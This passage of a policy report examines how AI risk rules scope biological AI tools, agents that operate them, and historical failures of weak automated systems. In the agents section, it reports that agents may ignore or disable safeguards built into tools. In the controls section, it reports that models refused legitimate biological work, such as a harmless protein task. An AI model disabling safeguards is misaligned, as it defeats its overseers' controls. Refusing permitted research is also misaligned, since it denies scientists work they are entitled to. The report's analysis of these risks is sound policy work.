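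A better comparison is with what a laboratory could learn by experiment. In *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) says biological tools compress years of experiments into work on a computer. She adds that safety methods for chatbots, such as filtering content and refusing requests, are poorly suited to these tools.

Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots mainly make misuse easier, because they can explain things to people who lack training. He thought biological tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they might let skilled people create something worse than any natural pathogen. He expected a combination of the two to have both effects.

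### How RAND rated 57 tools

The most detailed attempt to rank biological tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to automated experiments, and found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

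The researchers then chose 57 state-of-the-art tools to assess more closely, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. They gave each tool a single score based on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the results. Thirteen tools were rated red, which means high concern and a recommendation to act. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated amber, which means they need case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

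Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download and run them. This is worrying, but it is partly a result of the scoring method. Availability raises a tool's score, so an open tool is more likely to be red than an equally capable private one. The result is therefore better evidence that dangerous tools are easy to get than that developers are especially careless with the most dangerous ones.

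A red rating is mainly a reason to test a tool, though the index is also easy to misread as a measurement of risk. The researchers picked the 57 tools because they were advanced and varied, so the finding that nearly a quarter were red doesn't apply to the other thousand or so. Zakaria's recommendations include urgent, deeper assessment of the priority tools, along with threat modelling and cost-benefit analysis.

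RAND is building an observatory that will update the ratings continuously, with summaries for the public and more detail for trusted governments. It will also include a calculator for developers to estimate a new tool's risk, though RAND doesn't intend the result as a safety certificate.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

Another common statistic is that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards, a figure given in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues). It probably comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described a database of more than 360 biological models, of which fewer than 3% had safeguards such as filtered training data, refusals or limits on access.

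A newer and larger count gives almost the same percentage. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and 3.2% of them had a documented safeguard. But the database includes frontier language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other biological models, the share was 1.4%. Epoch AI's staff checked every recorded safeguard by hand, but they used a language model to extract most of the data, so they may have missed some safeguards and the true share could be a little higher.

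Neither percentage measures how many dangerous tools lack safeguards. Many of the models would be of little use to an attacker, so their developers may have had no reason to add any. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. For example, ESM3's developers removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data for the version anyone can download. A more useful statistic would be the share of red-rated tools with safeguards that work.

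That would be hard to establish, because a documented safeguard may do little. Epoch AI points out that if developers leave data out of training but release the model's weights, others can restore the missing ability by training the model further. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers have not thoroughly tested many of these safeguards.

### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) found no known case of anyone misusing a current biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. It argues that assessing a tool's abilities on their own isn't enough, because an attacker would still have to make something physical and use it. It calls for studies that cover the whole process and compare an attacker who has the tool with one who has only existing resources, including the internet.

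The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because biological attacks are rare with or without AI and many of the most capable tools are only a few years old. The tools' technical limits are a stronger reason for scepticism. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models have only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease and how easily it spreads. Someone would need to predict both to design a pandemic pathogen. Both depend on interactions between a virus, the cells it infects and the immune system, and scientists lack the large experimental datasets a model would need to learn them.

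More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by the security think tank Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that large biological models still do poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Tools built for one purpose still outperform the large models at specific tasks.

Laboratory results are mixed. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA companies use to screen orders no longer recognised them. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper on reviewing such research before it starts, reports that the software could be updated to catch the redesigned proteins, and that those tested in a laboratory weren't active enough. Zakaria, however, cites a study in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that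 infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses killed *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, and a virus that causes a human pandemic would be much harder to design, but the study shows that AI can already design a working virus of some kind.

Practical skill is another barrier. A person needs training to choose a tool, prepare its inputs and judge its results. Most designs fail, so someone also has to filter them and test the best ones in a laboratory. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without language models suggests that beginners would find this testing hard, since very few in either group finished the core sequence.

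All this supports a low estimate of the risk today, but it does not justify exempting these models permanently. Better data could remove the limits on prediction, and a human-level threshold would not reflect the change. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes one way to prepare, the "if–then" monitoring proposed in the National Academies report. Officials would decide beforehand which observable developments would justify a response. The release of a large dataset linking viral genes to transmissibility could be one such development.

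### Easing several steps of a long chain

A tool that can't produce a weapon by itself might still make an attack more likely. Qureshi and colleagues, whose analysis of ESM3 also covers its legal status, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. An attacker has to succeed at all of them. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

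P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Suppose an attack has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack then has about a 0.8% chance of succeeding. If a tool raises the chance at four of the steps to 60%, the attack's overall chance doubles to about 1.6%, although no single step became much easier.

Qureshi and colleagues take the general argument from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who also considered how many people might attempt an attack. Sandberg and Nelson assumed that attackers' resources follow a power law, with many weak groups and very few strong ones. Suppose, for example, that the number of groups with resources of at least x is proportional to 1/x^a. If a tool halves the resources an attack requires, the number of groups able to attempt one doubles when a is 1 and quadruples when a is 2. A small reduction in difficulty could therefore matter more by adding attackers than by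 helping those who were already capable.

Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They call this judgement subjective and sorted their conclusions into broad categories, such as "likely" and "realistic possibility", to avoid implying false precision. They didn't measure how much easier any step became. Building and weaponisation also involve physical work, which software can help plan but can't carry out. The assessment used the downloadable version of ESM3, whose training data left out some pathogens, so the model may be less capable with dangerous proteins than with ordinary ones.

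Multiplying the success rates can also support the sceptics' case. If one of the three steps that ESM3 doesn't affect has a success rate of only 0.1%, perhaps because the materials are very hard to get, the tool still doubles the overall risk, but only from 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 31,000. The steps also aren't independent, because a group with good scientists is likely to do well at several of them, and such a group may gain less from a tool than the calculation suggests.

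Qureshi and colleagues present the chain argument as a reply to Peppin and colleagues, but the two positions are closer than that implies. The argument shows that partial help can raise the risk. Finding out whether the increase is large would require estimating how difficult every step is with and without the tool, which is the kind of study Peppin and colleagues ask for. Nobody has published convincing estimates, partly because legal and ethical limits make the necessary experiments very difficult.

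### Agents that operate the tools

Much of the sceptical case depends on the skill needed to use biological tools, so it would weaken if a language model could supply that skill. RAND researchers tested this in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026). They turned seven frontier models into agents by giving them software for browsing the web and running code. Four were closed models from American companies, and the other three had weights that anyone could download.

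The first test measured whether agents could choose a suitable tool. Of its 61 questions, 32 were only about a tool's function, such as which program designs proteins. Many of the models got about 80% of these right, even without multiple-choice options. The other 29 questions described a biological goal that carried some risk, and scores fell to roughly 30% to 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse, perhaps because the questions were harder.

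In the second test, agents had to operate ESM3 and a program that forecasts how viruses might evolve to escape immunity, both of which the Global Risk Index had marked as priorities. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task, without human help. Most of the agents that agreed to try could navigate and run the software, but few succeeded every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in handling data. Giving the agents more biological information didn't reliably help, which suggests that even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told.

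Two of the closed models refused most of the tasks involving viral proteins, while the downloadable models refused far less often. The best downloadable models were about as reliable as the closed ones on a harmless task, redesigning a protein that glows green. Lee and colleagues caution that this task was too easy to reveal a gap in more advanced design skills.

These results show that agents can take over some of the work of a trained operator. They don't show that agents can design a dangerous protein, because the researchers didn't make any of the designs in a laboratory or check whether they would function. The researchers had also installed the tools beforehand. They had no comparison group of people, so they couldn't measure how much more an agent helps a novice than reading the instructions would. But the test may understate the risk in one respect, since a real user could correct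 an agent's mistakes. Developers have also released more capable models since.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier AI, drew on this study a month later in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The paper argues that agents and biological tools together may create greater risks than either does alone. An agent might make biological work easier for a novice by choosing and running tools, or extend what an expert can do by coordinating many of them. It might also reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, which would weaken any safeguard that relied on keeping the original private.

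The Forum calls these concerns preliminary and bases much of the brief on conversations with experts, so the brief adds little independent evidence about the size of the risk. But it shows that an industry body accepts the need to test agents and tools together. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects using them together to become routine. He told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that biologists will soon send questions to agents, which will call on several narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

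### What the pair means for scope

An agent and a biological tool could each fall outside the definition even though together they could do something it ought to cover. Google DeepMind recognises in its plan that dangerous abilities can be assembled from parts. In biology, an agent that can plan and explain but can't predict how a protein folds can be paired with a tool that predicts folding but can't plan. How well a rule handles the pair depends on what the rule measures.

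| Rule | Tool alone | Agent alone | Agent using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people at most cognitive tasks | Out of scope | Depends on its general ability | Hardly changes, because the tool adds one narrow skill |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Out of scope by default, as with ESM3 | In scope if its model is among the most advanced | The tool adds no duties for its own developer |
| A company's threshold for biological weapons | Out of scope unless the company covers such tools | In scope if it gives enough help | In scope if testers give the agent the tool |
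| A rule that names dangerous biological functions | In scope if it performs one | In scope if it performs one | In scope if the pair performs one |

Comparing an AI agent with a person makes sense when the concern is that the agent will replace the trained person who operates a tool. The companies' thresholds for helping novices come close to making this comparison. The comparison doesn't help assess what the tool itself contributes, because no person could supply that.

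Company thresholds can cover an agent combined with a biological model without new wording, if testers connect the agent to the relevant tools. But a company can't test its agent with more than a thousand tools, and a tool released next year could change the result for an agent already on sale. Developers would need to retest when an important tool appears, and an index like RAND's could help them decide which tools matter.

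Training compute is a poor way to identify the tools. Epoch AI found that the reported training runs for biological models used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations, so even the largest used only a hundredth of the operations needed to meet the threshold in S. 2938. A law could set a lower threshold for biology. Peppin and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that a US executive order, since rescinded, did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Epoch AI thinks that data quantity and quality limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

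### Controls and their cost to research

Restricting biological tools hinders medical research in a way that restricting most other dangerous technology doesn't, because the same prediction can serve an attack or a vaccine. For example, forecasting how a virus might escape immunity lets researchers update a vaccine in advance. Bengio and colleagues say governments face a difficult choice between restricting open tools and actively supporting their development.

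NTI reports that, according to interviews, language models' safeguards often block legitimate biological work. The RAND tests support this, since one closed model sometimes refused even the task with the glowing protein. *Virologist Opinions*, a paper on how to govern AI in virology, warns that badly designed rules could hold back useful research without reducing the risk much, and that judging a tool only by its theoretical potential for misuse may exaggerate the danger.

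Building refusals into biological tools, as chatbot developers do with chatbots, would probably work badly. A chatbot can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, but a biological tool receives a sequence or a structure, which can look the same whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* describes early experiments with refusals in AlphaFold 3, which showed how hard it is to balance safety with usefulness.

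Managed access is more promising for the few tools that cause the most concern. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework in which developers would assign each tool a risk level, offer different levels of access and check that users have a legitimate purpose. Most biologists would notice no difference if the checks applied only to tools like the 13 that RAND rated red. Scientists outside well-known institutions could still face delays. Universities build most of these tools and often lack the staff or money to run an access system. Managed access also comes too late for the eight red tools that are already fully open.

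*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that evaluations and built-in safeguards apply only once a model exists, and supports reviewing risks and benefits before one is built. A funder could ask whether a project needs data on dangerous pathogens before paying for it. This would not affect most projects, but it would put more pressure on reviewers to predict what a model will be able to do.

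Companies could also limit what their agents do with high-risk tools, for example by requiring a person's approval or allowing only verified users. Scientists could still run the tools themselves, so this would hinder research less than withdrawing the tools. The Forum says companies would need to monitor the agent's use of tools and code, because the conversation alone may not look suspicious. It adds a warning that safeguards inside the tools probably won't be enough, since agents may ignore or disable them. But companies can't control agents that people build from downloaded models.

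Screening orders for synthetic DNA would still work in that case, and legitimate researchers would lose little beyond some time and privacy. The Microsoft study showed that screening can fail when AI changes a sequence enough, so providers will have to keep updating their software. Screening probably offers more protection for less harm to research than any other available control, and it doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether a model is general, narrow or as capable as a person.

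## Harm from weak automated systems: 1983, 2010 and 2018

A human-level threshold would exclude some automated systems that have caused harm, or come close to it, while being far less capable than people. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported a nuclear attack. In 2010, trading programs helped cause a brief collapse in US share prices. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

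### A car that never recognised a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified as a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

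| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Software's prediction of her movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two predictions above |
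| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

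Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, even with these limits, the car needed only about 135 feet to stop. It could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had predicted her path a little more than two seconds before impact, but the software detected the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left.

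The software then held off braking for another second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in that situation, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

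The delay in braking probably mattered less than the software's earlier confusion. Even if the software had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, Uber's limits on braking would have let it cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

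According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to test more cars.

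### Trading programs that reacted to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, in what is now known as the flash crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated it together. Their findings are dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's web page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes those findings at length and adds its own analysis of individual trades.

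The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

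That rule was dangerous because it made the program sell faster when trading volume rose. If the market traded 10,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 900 a minute and need about 83 minutes to sell all 75,000. If trading rose eightfold, it would sell 7,200 a minute and could finish in a little over 10 minutes. During the crash, trading volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

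Trading volume can be high even when few people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, often buy a contract and quickly sell it again at the same price, which adds to the volume without anyone holding the contract for long. They and other buyers absorbed some of the early selling. But as willing buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders started to sell their own holdings and rushed to take the last offers at each price. That pushed the price down further and made it more volatile, which led them to trade even faster. The extra trading could make the fund's program sell faster too.

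Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. By 2:45 p.m., the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in about 13 minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

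Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level, and there were few buyers when these orders took effect. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. In a survey that June, more than 80% of American financial advisers to small investors named reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as main causes of the volatility. Both views are consistent with a crash in which no single program had to be very capable. The fund's program ran as instructed, but its instructions didn't take price into account, which was dangerous in a market where other programs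 reacted within milliseconds.

### A satellite alarm connected to nuclear forces

The Soviet warning system of 1983 was automated, but it wasn't AI in today's sense. Its error shows how much the stakes depend on what a system is connected to. If the same software had been used to monitor the weather, the error would only have produced an incorrect reading of some clouds.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer processing satellite data reported that the United States had launched a missile, then several more. The system automatically passed the alarm to a higher command centre, and the alarm apparently went on to the General Staff (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported that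 the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable.

An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests how this might have happened. The sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were lined up that night, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The reflection would have looked like the hot gas from a missile. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to dedicate another satellite to watching the same bases from a different angle.

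Podvig argued in 2025 that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely and that people have somewhat exaggerated the danger, although the 2000 article he co-wrote had called the incident "all but disastrous". Popular accounts often claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, but his report had to pass through two more command centres before it reached the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, the country's leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have allowed a later launch order to reach the missiles. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

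The software was therefore connected to nuclear weapons only through several people and a requirement for physical evidence. The Soviet Union had considered launching on warning alone and rejected the idea. In the 1980s, officials also discussed a reserve command post that might launch missiles automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders. Podvig reports that the system never operated in this mode. Under either arrangement, software no more capable than this would have been far more dangerous.

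### Systems that are dangerous because they fail

The Tempe crash closely resembles Schuett's example of under-inclusiveness, a self-driving car that is too bad at recognising pedestrians to count as AI. Schuett credits the point to the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who made it two years before the crash. A human-level threshold makes the problem worse, because a system would have to perform well at its own task and at many others before the rules applied.

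Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue more broadly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people who debate AI policy often assume the systems in use work, without asking whether they do. A hiring program that can't tell good applicants from bad ones, for example, is harmful even if its makers have removed every bias.

The argument doesn't apply to every definition of AI. The OECD's definition, one of those Schuett collects, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. Uber's software made predictions about the woman's path, and the definition doesn't require predictions to be correct. The definition also covers harmless programs, so legislators who use it to include incompetent systems need another way to leave out the harmless ones, such as limiting the rules to particular uses.

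The Tempe crash also shows that "incompetent" can be too simple a description of an automated system. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, they were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She would probably have watched more carefully if the car had made a serious mistake every few minutes. A system that depends on human supervision may therefore be most dangerous when it works well enough that people stop watching it but still makes serious mistakes.

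False alarms reached the Soviet General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew the equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. The operators' distrust of the system protected people from its errors. But if a later system gave a false alarm only once in twenty years, its operators might find that alarm much harder to doubt.

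### Google DeepMind's case for excluding mistakes

The best argument for leaving such failures out of a plan for severe AI risk is the one Shah and colleagues give for excluding mistakes, the harms a system causes unknowingly. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a power cut because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

In cases of misuse or misalignment, a person or the AI system itself may look for ways around each safeguard. Mistakes involve no such adversary, so testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Shah and colleagues say that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit that this is partly because they set such a high bar for "severe".

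*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives another reason to think that ordinary testing can work for narrow systems. Wang and colleagues explain that a system built for one task has an obvious standard of success and a limited range of inputs, and that different testers should be able to reproduce each other's results. This is less true of a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. By this reasoning, weak narrow systems may need less new research than powerful general ones, even if they cause more accidents today.

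According to Podvig, Soviet nuclear planners required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Setting this target doesn't prove they met it, but it shows that engineers were working to prevent severe accidents long before modern AI.

Shah and colleagues recommend four measures against mistakes: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, adding "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and introducing systems in stages.

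### Applying the argument to the three events

Uber adopted versions of all four measures after the Tempe crash. Its software kept an object's history when the classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also fixed the radar problem, so Volvo's emergency braking could serve as a backup. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph.

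These changes support the claim that ordinary engineering can deal with mistakes, but they also show the claim's main weakness, which is that it depends on someone doing the engineering. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. A few trials on a closed road, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, might have revealed that the software wasn't ready. Wang and colleagues are right that testers can define the range of situations for a narrow system, but the designers of the software used in Tempe had left out a common situation.

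The flash crash doesn't fit the category of mistakes as neatly. Shah and colleagues would probably call it a structural risk, since it came from many programs interacting rather than from one system. Testing the fund's program alone might have shown only that it sold at the intended 9%. But a price limit on the program's sales might have prevented this crash, so one could reasonably count it as a mistake too.

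A short trading pause, imposed by the exchange and not by any of the traders, helped end the fall in the futures market. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, each followed by an orderly reopening. They argue that taxes or limits on high-frequency trading would probably pass the costs on to other investors. Safety engineering can therefore work even when the danger comes from many systems at once, provided that someone has authority over the place where they interact, but many other kinds of AI have no equivalent of an exchange.

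The 1983 alarm is in some ways the best example for Shah and colleagues. The software failed, but the procedures around it were designed to cope with false alarms. The Soviet Union did not let the software make the final decision, had people review its warnings, and required evidence from outside the system before a launch.

Nuclear warning is also the hardest case for staged introduction. Uber could start again on a short loop at low speed, where it could learn from minor failures before a major one happened. A nuclear warning system is meant to detect an event that has never occurred, so nobody can test it on a small real attack first. Training exercises carry their own risks. In 1978, a Soviet commander ran one on a live computer without telling the higher command centres, and the system reported an attack from China. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed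 missiles would have landed.

Podvig adds that secrecy prevents nuclear organisations from learning as much as they could from such incidents, and that complex systems can fail in ways nobody predicted. He thinks better practices can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. These limits matter because Shah and colleagues themselves argue that people can't wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. Ordinary engineering relies heavily on learning from failures, so it works well where small failures are likely to come first, but less well where the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

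Google DeepMind's exclusion of mistakes is therefore reasonable for its own research. The company can do more about misuse and misalignment of its models than about car testing or missile warnings, and engineers already know many of the remedies for mistakes. The exclusion is much harder to justify in a law or government programme. In Tempe, the known remedies had no effect until someone required the company testing the car to apply them. The NTSB found that the US government's guidance gave no way to evaluate a self-driving system, and called for safety risk management requirements for tests on public roads.

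Improving a system's capabilities is also one of the four remedies, so a weaker system will usually make more mistakes in the same job. For this kind of harm, a threshold that includes only highly capable systems leaves out the ones most likely to fail. The difference in harm between weaker and stronger systems may shrink if people give the stronger ones more important jobs, where each mistake does more damage.

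### Which threshold excludes each event

None of the three systems would meet a human-level capability threshold, but severity thresholds treat the events very differently.

| Event | Actual harm | Worst plausible harm | Would lowering the capability threshold bring it into scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | One death | Several deaths | No, because the harm is too small |
| Flash crash, 2010 | A 5.1% fall in the E-mini, soon reversed, and large losses for some traders | A longer financial crisis | Depends on how one measures the loss |
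| Soviet alarm, 1983 | None | Nuclear war | Yes |

The Tempe crash killed one person, far below California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. NTSB testimony to the US Senate put US road deaths at 36,560 in 2018, or about 100 a day, and attributed most of these crashes to human error. It therefore makes sense to exclude a single death from a plan for catastrophic risk, although doing so doesn't make the death less serious or the company less responsible.

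The flash crash shows how hard it can be to measure severity. California's other test is a loss of more than $1 billion. At 2:45 p.m., American companies had lost far more than that in market value. Half an hour later, most of the loss had disappeared, and anyone who hadn't traded had lost little. Those who sold at the bottom had lost money to the people who bought from them. Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes temporarily reduce some traders' confidence but probably do little damage to the market's ability to allocate money and risk. The outcome might have been different if the fall had continued until banks or funds began to fail.

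Even one nuclear explosion over a city could kill far more people than any severity threshold in use requires, so only the capability threshold excludes the 1983 case. If Podvig is right, the alarm was very unlikely to cause a war, but that was because of Soviet procedures, which aren't part of the capability threshold. The threshold would still exclude the same software if a government connected it directly to its missiles.

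### Automation in weapons and power grids today

Russia's official policy now gives early warning a more prominent role than Soviet practice did. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone. He adds that the government may only want to make potential attackers less certain of its response. The Soviet Union's reasons for waiting for explosions still apply, so he expects the basic procedures haven't changed.

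If they did change, the accuracy of the warning software would matter much more, and leaders would have only minutes to find an error like the one in 1983. Better software could make a false alarm less likely, but it wouldn't restore the protection of waiting for physical evidence. A rule on how nuclear forces may use automated warnings would address this risk directly, whether the warnings came from a simple algorithm or a very capable AI system.

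The European Union has chosen a rule of this kind for AI in critical infrastructure, where its high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose. These duties could apply to Google DeepMind's example of an agent that overloads a power line, even if the agent were much worse at the job than a human engineer. But the EU postponed them in 2026, and they won't apply until December 2027. Until then, preventing such mistakes will depend on grid operators' own safety engineering and on what other existing laws require of them.

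## Arguments that an existential catastrophe does not need human-level AI

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Even a nuclear war might not qualify, because survivors might be able to rebuild. One common reason for limiting AI risk to human-level systems is the belief that only they could cause an existential catastrophe.

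Several researchers reject the belief that an existential catastrophe needs human-level AI, but they disagree about what weaker AI could do. Some think it could make existing dangers such as nuclear war more likely. Others think a narrow system could cause a global catastrophe directly, or that many moderate harms could together bring down civilisation. Some of these arguments rely on more capable AI than they first appear to.

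### AI that makes other dangers worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Ord's term "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the development of something worse. Their case for treating AI as a risk factor has three premises and a conclusion:

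1. Humanity already faces existential risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and other sources.
2. Keeping these risks low depends on cooperation between governments, working political institutions and a public that can agree on basic facts.
3. AI that already exists, or is close to release, damages all of these.
4. AI therefore increases existential risk even if nobody ever builds a human-level system.

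The programs that choose posts on social media are one example. Companies design them to keep people reading, which tends to promote angry and misleading material. False claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, and similar claims could lead to far more deaths in a deadlier one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear-armed states.

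The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is incomplete, because AI can also help people design vaccines, defend computer networks and respond to disasters. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge such benefits but leave them almost entirely aside. Their evidence supports the claim that some uses of AI increase existential risk, which is weaker than the claim that AI increases it overall.

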